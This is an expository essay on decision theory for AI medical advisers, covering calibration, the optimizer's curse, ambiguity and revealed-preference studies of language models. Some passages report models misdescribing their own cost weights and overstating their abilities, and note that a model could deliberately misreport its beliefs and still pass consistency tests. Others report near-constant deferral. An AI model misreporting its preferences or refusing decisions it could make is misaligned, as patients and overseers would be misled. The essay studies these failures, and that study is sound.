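Calibration also varies with the subject. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) gave six models 2,000 medical examination questions. They grouped the answers by stated confidence and measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The gap ranged from 6 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to nearly 13 for GPT-4o. Averaged across the models, it was about 4 points for questions about skin and 14 for social and preventive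 medicine, where the models were overconfident.

A newer model, GPT-6 Sol, did better than those models in *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026). Every answer to which it assigned a probability of at least 0.90 was correct. It assigned probabilities that high on almost all the examination questions but on only 44% of 52 case descriptions. Some of the other models were calibrated differently on the two tasks, so a hospital cannot assume that a model that is well calibrated on an examination will also be well calibrated on patients.

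Confidence in an examination answer also differs from the probability that a particular patient is ill. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* asked models for the probability that a patient needs emergency care. The models shown in its main comparison had AUROCs between 0.95 and 0.99, but most of the models tested gave poorly calibrated probabilities. The paper suggests that a hospital review a sample of past cases and choose the cut-off that would have minimised its losses. If a false alarm has a loss of 1 and a missed emergency a loss of 10, and patients rated at 0.3 have a true risk of 0.091, the hospital should use 0.3 as its cut-off. This works as long as the model ranks patients well and the relation between its ratings and the true risks stays the same. But each cut-off suits only one ratio of losses, so an adviser serving patients with different preferences would still need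 to correct the probabilities.

Putting probabilities into words adds another source of error. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) finds that language models take such words to mean higher probabilities than people do. *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) quotes human estimates in which "very unlikely" means about 10%. That is just above the first patient's threshold, so even a "very unlikely" disease is worth treating in her case.

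The largest error in these studies was in mathematics. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures that it had at least a 50% chance of settling. They removed 13, mostly because someone had already solved them or the statement was faulty. The model gave the other 87 an average probability of 0.617 but solved only nine, or about 10%. Its ranking was still informative, since it solved 4 of the 17 problems it had rated at 0.75 or higher but only 5 of the other 70.

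Some of this overconfidence may come from how the model compiled the list. It selected problems that seemed solvable, which tends to favor problems whose difficulty it has underestimated. The gap might have been smaller for problems chosen by someone else.

### The optimizer's curse

An adviser that chooses the best-looking option faces the same difficulty, even if its estimates are right on average. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, named the effect and brought it to the attention of decision analysts. Write μ_i for the true value of option i and v_i for the adviser's estimate. Let k be the option with the highest estimate and b the option that is truly best. Then

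v_k − μ_k ≥ v_b − μ_k ≥ v_b − μ_b.

The first inequality holds because k has the highest estimate, and the second because b has the highest true value. The last expression averages zero because the estimates are right on average. The first expression, which is how much the adviser overstates the value of its pick, therefore averages zero or more. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) points out that this overstatement averages exactly zero only if the adviser is certain to pick b.

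Suppose every option is worth 0, and an adviser's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. If the adviser picks the option with the highest estimate, it overstates that option's value by 0.85 on average when it compares three options, 1.54 when it compares ten and 3.2 when it compares 1,000. A system that can search thousands of treatments or investments will therefore overstate the value of its pick by more than a human adviser with a short list, even if its estimates are as accurate as the human's.

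The overstatement is smaller when one option is clearly better than the others. For three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, it is 0.54, and the adviser picks the best one 73% of the time. At two standard deviations apart, it is 0.21. Smith and Winkler's original article gave figures that were too low, 0.22 and 0.05, because of a simulation error that a reader at a consulting firm noticed and that their 2007 correction explains.

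The statistician Andrew Gelman argues in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the estimate is too optimistic but the decision is sound. That is true if the adviser knows equally much about every option, because the option with the highest estimate is still the best bet. But the decision can also be wrong if the adviser knows some options better than others. Suppose a standard drug is known to be worth 1, and 1,000 new drugs are all worth 0. The best-looking new drug gets an estimate of about 3.2, so the adviser recommends it and the patient gives up a better treatment.

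### Correcting the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what the adviser knew about options of that kind beforehand. Suppose their true values follow a normal distribution with mean m and variance τ², and the estimates have errors with variance σ². The corrected estimate is

m + s · (v_i − m), where s = τ² / (τ² + σ²).

The shrinkage factor s lies between 0 and 1 and pulls each estimate toward the mean. If τ and σ are both 1, then s is one half, so an option that looks 3 better than average counts as 1.5 better. If all the options have the same true value, τ is 0 and the correction removes every apparent difference between them. The corrected figure is the average true value of options with that estimate, so it stays right on average even after the adviser has picked the highest.

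The correction can also change which option ranks first. Suppose m is 0 and τ is 1. Option A has an estimate of 3 with an error of standard deviation 2, so its shrinkage factor is 1/5 and its corrected value is 0.6. Option B has an estimate of 2 with an error of standard deviation 0.5, so its factor is 0.8 and its corrected value is 1.6. The adviser should therefore recommend B.

To use the formula, an adviser must know how widely the true values vary. Suppose it compares 1,000 options when τ and σ are both 1. The best-looking one has an estimate of about 4.6 and a true value of about 2.3. An adviser that wrongly assumed τ was 3 would multiply the estimate by 0.9 and report 4.1, leaving most of the overstatement in place. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* warns that people usually assume too wide a spread because they use it to express their own ignorance.

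Past cases can help correct this overstatement. Van Zwet and Gelman (2020), in *A proposal for informative default priors scaled by the standard error*, suggest using a large collection of similar studies to estimate how large true effects usually are relative to the errors in measuring them. An adviser on new drugs could use earlier trials to learn how much of the benefit seen in early results usually remains in later ones. Another remedy is to choose an option on one set of evidence and estimate its value on a second, independent set, which another copy of the same model would not provide. Splitting the evidence removes the overstatement without any assumption about the spread of true effects, but the choice then rests on only part of the evidence.

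Errors about what a person wants have the same effect as errors about the facts. Suppose an adviser knows the probability of every outcome exactly, and ten treatments would suit a patient equally well. If it estimates each treatment's value to her with an error of standard deviation 1, it overstates the value of its favourite by 1.54 on average, just as before. A clinical trial would not reveal this mistake, because the adviser is right about the medical outcomes.

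Mistaken trade-off weights are worse than separate errors, because one wrong weight affects many options. An adviser might give too little weight to feeling in the violinist's hands and so rank a numbing treatment first. Shrinking all the estimates by the same factor would not help, because that treatment would still rank first.

### A range of probabilities

Suppose one study gives the first patient a 0.05 probability of disease, another gives 0.2, and her doctor cannot tell which study fits her better. Economists call this ambiguity. If the probability is 0.05, she should decline treatment, since her expected loss is 0.5 without treatment and 0.95 with it. At 0.2 those losses are 2 and 0.8, so she should accept treatment.

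In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler axiomatized a rule for such cases, called maxmin expected utility. The decision maker considers a set of probabilities, finds the lowest expected utility each option could have, and picks the option for which this is highest. The worst-case expected loss is 0.95 for treatment and 2 for holding back, so a decision maker following the rule would choose treatment.

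Gilboa and Schmeidler weakened the independence axiom so that it applies only when both options are mixed with a result whose value is certain. They also added an axiom that allows people to hedge by preferring a mixture of two ambiguous options to either one alone. People whose preferences satisfy these axioms and a few technical ones choose as if they followed the maxmin rule.

This protection leaves the patient worse off if the lower probability, 0.05, is correct, because her expected loss is then 0.95 instead of 0.5. The rule leads to the same choice even if most of the evidence favours 0.05. The effect is clearer with a third option, a mild drug that gives her a loss of 0.9 whether or not she is ill.

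| | Probability 0.05 | Probability 0.1 | Probability 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Hold back | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Mild drug | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The maxmin rule now recommends the mild drug, whose worst case is 0.9. But the drug is best only if the probability lies between 0.09 and 0.1. A patient might reasonably want it as insurance, but she should know that it is almost certainly not the best option for her true probability.

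The recommendation also depends heavily on who sets the range. If the doctor dismissed the second study and set the upper limit at 0.08, holding back would have the smallest worst case, 0.8. Minimax regret, which an adviser can use when it is unsure of a patient's utilities, depends on the limits in the same way.

### Plans that work across many models

Experts sometimes disagree about how the world works, as well as about individual probabilities. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, developed robust decision making for problems of this kind, such as climate policy. Analysts simulate a proposed plan in hundreds or thousands of possible futures, each based on different assumptions. They then look for the combinations of assumptions under which it fails, and revise the plan to address them. They aim for a plan that does tolerably well in most of the futures,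 even if it is not the best plan for any of them.

RAND analysts applied the method to the long-term plan of a water agency in southern California. The plan failed mainly when rainfall declined sharply, imported supplies shrank and less rain soaked into the ground at the same time. The agency could therefore watch for those conditions and take expensive measures only if the conditions developed, without first agreeing on a probability for climate change.

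The patient may also have a plan like this. Suppose she can take the test that is right 90% of the time for both sick and healthy patients, and that the pain and trouble of taking it add 0.2 to her loss. If she accepts treatment only after a positive result, her expected loss is about 0.35 at a probability of 0.05 and 0.48 at 0.2. This plan is better than treating, holding back or taking the mild drug at every probability in the range, so she does not need to know which study is right, though she does need to know that the test is as accurate as claimed.

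Robust decision making still requires some judgements about probability. Someone decides which futures to simulate, and an analyst who reports that a plan succeeds in 80% of them invites the reader to treat them as equally likely. Someone also has to decide what counts as tolerable, which is a preference. The method is most useful when it identifies a plan such as the test, and less useful when every plan fails badly in at least one future.

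### Situations the model leaves out

A range of probabilities cannot cover an event that nobody has thought of. The risk analyst Tony Cox considered this problem in a 2020 article on what he calls open-world novelty. Analysts normally ask what might go wrong, how likely it is and how bad it would be. Cox argues that in a sufficiently complex system these questions may have no answer in advance, because nobody can list everything that could happen. He draws on methods from robotics and machine learning, in which a system acts, observes the results and changes its plan when something unexpected occurs.

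Omitting one unlikely condition can reverse the advice. Suppose the first patient might have a third condition, unknown to her adviser, in which treatment would cause a loss of 100 and holding back would do no harm. Without this condition, treatment looked better than holding back by 1.2. If the condition's probability is subtracted from that of good health, a probability of just over 1.2% is enough to make holding back the better choice.

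In one test in the rheumatology study, the correct diagnosis was missing from the list of answers. Six of the nine model configurations still gave a wrong diagnosis with enough confidence to pass a cut-off of 0.90, and the other three chose "None of the above". The cut-off offers little protection in such cases because the stated probability only compares the listed diagnoses with one another.

Offering an answer such as "none of these" helps, and a hospital can estimate from past cases how often it should apply. That gives the probability of a surprise but not how bad it would be. Cox's approach suggests favouring steps that the patient can reverse. If she can start on a low dose and stop when she feels unwell, an unforeseen reaction does her much less harm than it would after surgery. However, a sick patient recovers more slowly on a low dose.

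### Whether one probability is always enough

Followers of Savage, usually called Bayesians, hold that a decision maker never needs more than one probability to make a choice. If the doctor thinks the two studies are equally likely to be right, the patient's probability of disease is the average of 0.05 and 0.2, or 0.125. Treating has an expected loss of 0.875, and not treating has an expected loss of 1.25. The doctor would get the same figures by calculating the expected losses under each study and averaging them, so she needs only the average probability for this choice.

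The disagreement between the studies still affects how much she should do to learn more. If she could find out which study was right, she would accept treatment in one case and not in the other, with an average loss of 0.65. Finding out is therefore worth 0.225 to her. It would be worth nothing if both studies had given 0.125. An adviser that reports only the average hides whether the studies disagree, though a Bayesian adviser could easily report both estimates.

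Critics ask where the equal weights came from. If the doctor gave the lower study a weight of three quarters, the average would be 0.0875 and the patient should hold back. They argue that when the evidence favours neither weighting, the precise number and the advice based on it are made up.

They also point to an experiment that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first choice suggests that they think the probability of black is below one third, and the second that they think it is above one third. Many keep their answers after someone explains this conflict. The maxmin rule allows both choices because each favors the bet with known odds.

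Bayesians reply that such people can miss good opportunities. Suppose one ticket pays $90 if the ball is black, another pays $90 if it is yellow, and each costs $1. Someone who follows the maxmin rule and cares only about the money values each ticket at nothing, since there may be no black balls or no yellow ones. If she is offered the tickets one at a time, she refuses both, although together they are worth $60. She would buy both if she knew that the second would be offered too. This objection applies with some force to automated advisers, which often answer one question without knowing what the person will ask next.

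In practice the two sides often agree. They give the same advice whenever all the plausible probabilities lie on the same side of the patient's threshold. When the threshold falls inside the range, holding back is the better choice for the first patient only if the lower study has more than about a 73% chance of being right. An adviser can ask the doctor whether it does, which is easier to answer than how likely the disease is. The doctor may be able to answer without settling on an exact figure. If the doctor cannot, and no test is available, the patient has to decide how cautious to be.

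## Measuring the preferences behind a language model's advice

A language model's recommendations imply a tradeoff between missing a disease and treating a healthy patient, even though the model has no table of utilities like Pathfinder's. Researchers can prompt the model to state this tradeoff, or they can infer it from the model's recommendations for many patients. Economists have long inferred people's preferences from what they buy, and call these revealed preferences.

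### Why choices alone are not enough

Suppose a hospital finds that an adviser recommended treatment for every patient whose true risk of disease was above 0.2, and for no one below that. An adviser with accurate probabilities would do this if it counted a missed disease as four times as bad as a needless treatment, because its threshold would be 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. Two other advisers would leave the same record.

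| | Probability it assigns when the true risk is 0.2 | Cost of a missed disease relative to a needless treatment | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate adviser | 0.2 | 4 | 0.2 |
| Alarmist adviser | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Complacent adviser | 0.091 | 10 | 0.091 |

The reason is easiest to see in odds, which are p/(1 − p). Write r for the cost ratio c_FN/c_FP. An adviser recommends treatment when the odds it assigns to disease are above 1/r. If it always assigns k times the true odds, it recommends treatment when

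true odds > 1/(k · r).

We can therefore infer only the product k · r from the record, and it is 4 for all three advisers. A longer record would not help, because the three never disagree about a patient. But they need different corrections before they can properly advise the first patient, for whom a missed disease is ten times as bad as a needless treatment. The complacent adviser already uses her ratio but needs better probabilities. The accurate one needs a new ratio, and the alarmist one needs both.

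Choices with known odds, such as lotteries, can in principle help separate an adviser's preferences from its beliefs, because its beliefs don't affect those choices. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) tested this in a simulation, where replacing 25 of an agent's 50 uncertain choices with lotteries narrowed the range of plausible utilities by less than 1%. With a language model, researchers can also try asking directly for its probabilities.

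### From decisions to costs

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, built a method on this idea. It has five steps:

1. The researchers describe a patient to the model and ask for the probability p that the patient has a certain condition.
2. In a separate conversation, they give the same description and ask whether the model can make a decision, and what it would decide if it had to. The result is a diagnosis of disease, a diagnosis of no disease, or a deferral.
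3. They write down the expected loss L of each decision. It is (1 − p) · c_FP for diagnosing disease, p · c_FN for diagnosing no disease, and c_defer for deferring.
4. They assume that the model makes decision a with probability exp(−L_a) / Σ exp(−L_b), where the sum runs over all three decisions. This is the logit model, which economists often use for choices with a random element. A computer then finds the three costs that make the observed decisions most probable.
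5. They read off two ratios, c_FN/c_FP and c_defer/c_FP.

Suppose the fitted losses are 1 for a false positive, 10 for a false negative and 0.5 for deferring. For a patient with a 0.2 probability of disease, the expected losses are 0.8 for diagnosing disease, 2 for diagnosing no disease and 0.5 for deferring. The logit model predicts that the language model will defer 51% of the time, diagnose disease 38% of the time and diagnose no disease 11%. If all three fitted losses were ten times as large, it would predict deferral 95% of the time. The overall size of the fitted losses therefore reflects how consistent the decisions are, and only the ratios between them describe preferences.

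The accuracy of the ratios depends on the accuracy of the reported probabilities. Yamin and colleagues added random errors that changed those probabilities by about 10% on average, and the typical cost ratio moved by at most 2.5%. Averaging five reports from the model moved it by less than 2%. But these checks cover only random errors and would not detect a consistent one. If a model always reported half the odds it based its decisions on, the fitted ratio of the cost of a missed disease to that of a false alarm would be twice the real one.

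### What the models' decisions implied

Yamin and colleagues applied the method to four diagnostic problems. Two, on structural heart disease and diabetes, used patient data. The other two, on fever and crying in children, used probability models that a clinician had specified. The language models were GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning effort, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout.

The researchers also asked each model what costs it would use, both in general and for particular patients. They then calculated how often its decisions were best under the stated costs and under the fitted costs. For the last two columns of the table, they changed the prompt and fitted the costs again.

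| Model | Costs stated in general | Costs stated for each case | Fitted costs | Fitted costs, model given the true probability | Fitted costs, model told which costs to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal effort | 24% | 28% | 82% | 90% | 77% |
| GPT-5, high effort | 58% | 58% | 75% | 99% | 77% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 32% | 73% | 99% | 74% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 60% | 61% | 91% | 77% |

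The comparison favours the fitted costs because the researchers chose them to match the same decisions, but the gap is still very large for GPT-5 at minimal effort and for DeepSeek-R1. For Llama 4 Scout, the fitted costs barely outperform the model's statements about each case, and they don't account for nearly four in ten decisions.

A high match rate can also come from a model that does almost the same thing for every patient. In some of the tests, the models nearly always deferred, and any sufficiently low penalty for deferring reproduces that behaviour. These results give little evidence of how the models would weigh a missed disease against a false alarm.

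All the models tended to overstate how heavily they weighted a missed disease relative to a false alarm, which could mislead a patient. Suppose an adviser's stated ratio is 10, as the first patient wants, but its decisions imply a ratio of 3. It would then recommend treatment only above a probability of 0.25, so at her probability of 0.2 it would advise against a treatment she should take. Paté-Cornell wants developers to disclose a system's risk attitude, but on this evidence they cannot rely on the system's own description of it.

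The wording of the questions may explain part of the mismatch. The prompt defined "yes" to mean that the patient is likely to have the condition. A model that treated "likely" as "more likely than not" would use a threshold of 0.5 for every patient, and its fitted cost ratio would be about 1. Its answers would then be factual judgments that don't show how it would advise someone about treatment. The deferral option is also ambiguous, because a "no" to the question of whether the model can make a decision may only mean that the description is too short.

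All four models date from 2025, and their developers have since released stronger ones, so the ratios are out of date. But the procedure needs no access to a model's internal workings, so a hospital could repeat it on any model that answers in text. For the same reason, the procedure can describe what a model does but cannot explain why.

### Telling a model which costs to use

A model whose costs differ from a patient's would still be a useful adviser if it could adopt the costs she stated. Yamin and colleagues tested this by stating the three costs in the prompt and then fitting the costs again. The implied ratios usually moved toward the stated ones, but often stopped short or went too far. They moved the wrong way in one out of eight settings for GPT-5 at high effort and one out of four at minimal effort. DeepSeek-R1 went the wrong way most often. Llama 4 Scout overshot most often, and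 GPT-5 at high effort most often came close to the stated ratios.

The researchers also predicted how much each prompt should reduce the model's losses. The correlation between predicted and actual improvements was 0.56 when they assumed that the model would fully adopt the stated costs, and 0.91 when they used the costs implied by its new decisions. Most of the gap between predicted and actual improvements thus seems to come from models adopting the stated costs only partly. The researchers could calculate the second figure only after the model had made its new decisions, so it is not a forecast.

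In the emergency triage tests of *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, models responded much more strongly to stated costs than they did in the diagnostic problems. The triage tests required them to choose where to send a patient. In the diagnostic problems, even the prompt that stated the costs asked whether the patient was likely to have the condition, which may have weakened the effect of the costs. A developer who wants a model to follow a patient's preferences should probably ask it to recommend an action rather than judge how likely a condition is.

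Giving the models better probabilities also made them defer less, as if deferring had become more costly. The same thing happened when the probability in the prompt was one that the model itself had reported in another conversation, so it contained no outside information. If the new probability had only replaced the model's own estimate, the original fitted costs would have predicted the improvement. Predictions using those costs had a correlation of −0.26 with the actual improvements, compared with 0.75 after the researchers fitted the costs again.

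The ambiguity about deferral offers a simple explanation. A number in the prompt may make a model more likely to say that it can make a decision, without changing how it trades off errors. Whatever the cause, a hospital that adds a validated risk score to its chatbot's prompt should check the chatbot's decisions again, because the score may affect more than the chatbot's estimate of the risk.

### Whether stated probabilities guide decisions

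A developer can avoid these problems by asking the model only for a probability and using ordinary software to apply the patient's threshold. The patient's preferences then have their full effect. However, the software cannot use any information about the patient that affects the model's decisions but is missing from its stated probability.

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested for such missing information in the same four models and four diagnostic problems. Suppose a model gives 300 patients a probability of 0.2 and diagnoses disease in 100 of them. If the probability contains all the information relevant to the decision, the disease should be equally common among those 100 patients and the other 200. If instead 40% of the 100 and 10% of the 200 have it, the decisions contain information missing from the probabilities.

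All 16 combinations of model and problem failed this test. To see how much information the stated probability left out, the researchers used it to predict each patient's true condition, then added the model's decision to the prediction. Adding the decision reduced the average squared error by about 5% for GPT-5 at high effort and DeepSeek-R1, and by 15% for Llama 4 Scout. The reduction also varied by disease, averaging 2% across the models for fever and 16% for heart disease, where it reached 22% for DeepSeek-R1. A developer who plans to use only the stated probability should therefore run the test on the kind of patients the system will advise.

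The second test checks whether a model shifts toward the decisions that are relatively better for a sick patient as the stated probability of disease rises. Nine of the 16 combinations clearly passed, six gave results compatible with passing, and one, Llama 4 Scout on fever, failed.

Neither test requires any assumption about the model's costs, which makes them more general than the logit method. They apply to any agent whose probabilities q_a of taking each action a maximise

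Σ q_a · EU(a) − C(q),

where C is a convex penalty that allows for some randomness or a pull toward habitual choices. The logit model is the special case where C is Σ q_a · log q_a. The researchers prove that both conditions hold exactly when the decisions could come from such an agent, with the stated probabilities as its beliefs. Passing would still not prove that the model has those beliefs. A model sophisticated enough to misreport them on purpose could pass too.

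The stated probabilities can also conflict with one another. Suppose half of a group of patients have a rash, and a model gives a probability of 0.3 to those with the rash and 0.1 to those without. It should then give a probability of 0.2 to a patient if it knows only that she belongs to the group. The language models broke this rule by much more than a simple statistical model trained on the true probabilities did. Models that did well on the two tests of decisions did not necessarily do well here, so an adviser can act on its stated probabilities fairly reliably even when they conflict.

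### Consistency as a matter of degree

Counting how often a model picks the best option treats every mistake alike, even when two options are almost equally good. Helzner measures consistency on a scale that takes the size of the difference into account. The model's probability of choosing option a is

exp(α · EU(a)) / Σ exp(α · EU(b)),

with the worst result at a utility of 0 and the best at 1. If α is 0, the model chooses at random. As α grows, it chooses the best option more and more reliably. When one of two options is better by 0.1, a model with an α of 20 picks it 88% of the time and a model with an α of 70 picks it 99.9% of the time.

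This measure avoids much of the identification problem. Choices depend on beliefs and utilities only through expected utility, so an analyst can estimate α fairly precisely without knowing which beliefs and utilities produced it. In the simulations, raising the number of uncertain choices from 25 to 50 reduced the error in α by 27%, but beliefs and utilities were still hard to tell apart.

Helzner then applied the measure to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models chose between insurance claims to investigate, and between gambles on urns like Ellsberg's. They made about 300 choices at each of five settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. GPT-4o became less consistent at higher temperatures in both tasks. In the urn task, its α fell from about 110 at the lowest temperature to 52 at the highest.

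Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no clear trend, but this is weak evidence of a difference between the models. For the insurance claims, the study could reliably detect a change in Claude's α only if it was at least 36 per unit of temperature, so it could have missed a change as large as GPT-4o's, which was about 25. Helzner also warns against using α to rank models by how rational they are, because its value depends on the task and on the assumptions behind the estimate. The method also cannot distinguish a model that avoids ambiguous urns because their odds are unknown from one that has pessimistic beliefs about them.

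A high α would not make an adviser aligned. An adviser that always applied a cost ratio of 1 to the first patient would be perfectly consistent but would often give her the wrong advice. Its developers could still correct it by changing one number, whereas no single change would be enough if its implied ratio varied from case to case.

### Training models to be coherent

Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, tried to train six small models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families, with 2 to 12 billion parameters, to be more consistent. Organisations that must keep data on their own computers, or that cannot afford a large model for every query, often use models of this size.

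The researchers turned records from 20 public datasets, on subjects including medicine, finance, education and equipment failure, into short descriptions. One described a student with poor results who might drop out. They asked the model for the probability of the event five times and averaged the answers. They then asked it for a decision about the same case, with one of five pairs of error costs and one of eight framings. For the student, one version said that unnecessary support would cost 100 and that failing to intervene before a dropout would cost 1,000. Other framings presented the choice as buying insurance, placing a bet, or taking a certain payment instead of an uncertain one. The costs implied probability thresholds between 0.091 and 0.909, but no prompt stated them.

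This design separates two kinds of failure. A model may change its probability when the prompt mentions costs, even though the evidence is the same. It may also choose an action that does not follow from the probability it just gave. The untrained models did both. When they had to answer immediately, between a quarter and a half of each model's decisions contradicted the probability in the same reply. The probabilities also moved by 0.16 to 0.24 more than random variation would explain. A downward shift of 0.16 would take the first patient's probability from 0.2 to 0.04, below her threshold.

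In training, the target answer paired the model's own earlier probability with the best decision given that probability. The training data did not include the outcome of any case. The training could therefore make a model coherent without making it more accurate, and a model that began with a poor estimate of a risk would learn to act consistently on that estimate.

Training on short answers made every model's decisions more consistent with its stated probabilities. The improvement carried over well to subjects not in the training data, but less well to unfamiliar framings. When training left out a whole class of framings, such as bets and trades, 16% to 43% of the decisions in that class still contradicted the stated probability. A new framing hardly affected the stability of the probabilities, but a new subject doubled or tripled their remaining shift.

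Training on worked calculations gave the most consistent decisions. After this training, three of the larger models misapplied the costs in fewer than 2% of cases with familiar framings. But without training, those models were already wrong in only 5% to 8% of cases when asked to reason step by step. On unfamiliar classes of framing, three models did worse after training than before. They had apparently learned to do the calculation for particular kinds of payoff but not to recognise the same choice in a new form. A developer of a larger model might gain little from this training if the model already reasons well when asked.

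### Recognising that a choice is undecidable

The same study tested whether a model withholds a recommendation when it lacks the information to make one. In half the cases, the researchers removed the cost of a false positive, the cost of a false negative, or both. They replaced each removed sentence with an irrelevant one of similar length, such as a statement that the intervention takes about 45 minutes. The correct response was to give a probability, name the missing cost and make no decision.

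Without training, models that answered immediately identified what was missing, or that nothing was, in 11% to 43% of cases. After training on short answers, the smallest Gemma model was right 85% of the time and the others at least 93%. But the trained models still misapplied the costs in 12% to 27% of the complete cases. Yamin and colleagues got better results by dividing the work between two models. One checked whether any costs were missing and passed the complete cases to the other, which specialised in deciding. This arrangement gave five of the six models their highest overall accuracy, between 88% and 99%.

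Many people who ask a chatbot for advice never say how bad each mistake would be for them, so it would be useful for a model to notice when this information is missing. But the test is stricter than a decision analyst would be. If a patient has a 0.9 probability of disease, treatment is the better choice unless a needless treatment is more than nine times as bad as a missed disease, so an analyst could usually recommend treatment without asking how bad either mistake would be. A model trained to withhold a decision whenever this information is missing would give the patient no recommendation.

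### Inferring attitudes to risk

*Measuring risk preferences in large language models using adaptive binary search* (Cohen, Littor and colleagues, 2026) uses imaginary disasters to study how a model treats uncertainty about larger and smaller gains, which error ratios do not show. The model plays an incident commander who can send rescuers to one of two places. The safer option has a 60% chance of saving 40 people, and the riskier one has a 40% chance of saving N people. Both save 24 people on average when N is 60.

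The researchers varied N to find the point where the model switched to the riskier option. They started at 60, doubled or halved N until they had one value on each side of the switch, then tested midpoints until the two values were no more than five apart. They asked the same question 50 times at each step. The model had to divide seven priority points between the options, so it had to favour one but could still give the other some points.

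Six of the eight models switched when N was between 58 and 62, close to the risk-neutral answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched at 74 and Claude Haiku 4.5 at 80. At 80, the riskier option saves 32 people on average, eight more than the safer option. When the prompt stated the expected number of lives saved, Sonnet switched at 66 and Haiku at 62. Haiku's change could be due to chance, but Sonnet's probably is not.

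Adding the expected values to the prompt gave the model no new facts, because anyone could calculate them from the numbers already there. A stable attitude to risk should not depend on whether the prompt includes them. Some of the model's apparent caution may therefore come from not calculating the expected values, and a developer might reduce that caution just by including them in the prompt.

A single switching point also leaves open what kind of caution a model has. Sonnet's 74 fits a utility of x^0.66 for saving x people, so that each additional life adds a little less. It fits equally well a model that values every life the same but weights a probability p as p^1.52, in the way Buchak's theory allows. Changing the percentages would not help, because

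p^1.52 · x = (p · x^0.66)^1.52

apart from rounding, so the two formulas always rank such options in the same order. To tell them apart, researchers would need an option with two different results that both save someone, such as one that certainly saves some people and might save more.

### When caution hides overconfidence

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, collected probability estimates and risky decisions from language models. They offered each model a series of nine contracts for programming tasks. A contract paid $1 if the model completed the task and cost $1 if it failed. The model estimated its chance of success, then accepted or declined the contract. It could see the results of its earlier contracts, and the researchers chose the tasks so that it could complete about half of them.

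A risk-neutral agent should accept whenever its chance of success is above 0.5. An agent that declines at a stated chance of 0.7 behaves as if losing a dollar were more than 2.3 times as bad as gaining one is good. Barkan and colleagues used decisions like these to fit a utility function to each model. They found that the models were averse to risk and that their decisions were roughly consistent with maximising expected utility given their stated chances. But every model overstated its chance of success, and continued to do so after repeated failures.

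Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results show why it matters to measure both calibration and risk preference. By the fifth contract, it was accepting about half of the offers, the same share as a model that judged its own abilities perfectly, and its profits had risen. But its stated chance of success had fallen only slightly. Its caution was offsetting its overconfidence, so an observer who saw only how many contracts it accepted might wrongly conclude that it was well calibrated and risk neutral. If its developers corrected only the overconfidence, it would probably start to decline contracts that it could complete. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour, and its average profit stayed near zero.

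The experiment required switching off hidden reasoning in the models that have it, because they could otherwise have solved the task before estimating their chances of success. The results may differ with hidden reasoning on. They also concern gambles on a model's own performance, so they do not show how cautious it would be with a client's money.

Tuning experiments by Ouyang and colleagues suggest that training may be one source of such caution. The team also compared 50 models and found a wide range of attitudes to risk, which is hard to reconcile with the disaster experiment, where most models were close to risk neutral. The two studies used different models and different kinds of choice, and different methods of measuring risk aversion also rank people differently. A bank and a rescue service should each test a model on the kinds of decisions they make before relying on its attitude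 to risk.

Once developers know the attitude they want, they still have to get the system to apply it. *Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices* (2025) compared an older kind of system, which reasons from stored cases and probabilities, with prompted versions of GPT-4 and GPT-5. The test used three imaginary decision makers with low, medium and high risk tolerance. The two approaches matched the target choices about equally well, though the older system did slightly better for the person with medium risk tolerance. Both received the person's risk tolerance as a number, so the comparison shows how well they apply an attitude that someone has already measured.

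## When to follow the advice or hand over the decision

A hospital that measures an adviser's probabilities and preferences will usually find faults in both, so patients and doctors have to decide how much of a decision to leave to the adviser. A person can use the advice as evidence, adjusting her own probabilities and then choosing by her own preferences. She can follow the advice, doing what the system recommends without repeating the analysis. Or she can delegate, letting the system choose, usually before she knows what it will pick.

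Suppose an adviser with a threshold of 0.5 recommends that the first patient decline treatment. She can infer only that the adviser puts her probability of disease below 0.5. That probability could still be far above her own threshold of 0.091, so she should ask what it is. If she follows the recommendation, she accepts the adviser's preferences as well as its reading of the scan. If she has delegated the choice, she may never learn that the adviser's threshold differs from hers.

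Villiger (2026) argues in *AI-assisted rational decision-making* that it can be rational to accept a system's prediction of what one would prefer. Someone choosing among thousands of films should stop looking when the likely gain from further search no longer justifies the effort, and good recommendations let them stop sooner. But a system can also make its predictions come true by changing people's tastes, since viewers who keep accepting films that suit them only moderately may come to like such films. Villiger assumes that the system has no biases and that its users can roughly judge its accuracy. Even under these assumptions, he thinks the system cannot help with choices whose value a person cannot know in advance, because the relevant data do not exist.

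### Total trust

In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) ask when a person should delegate to a system she knows is imperfect. Their answer depends on how accurate the system's beliefs are, how closely its values match hers, and its reach, meaning the options and problems open to it. People already delegate to advisers whose values differ from their own, such as financial advisers who charge fees their clients would rather not pay.

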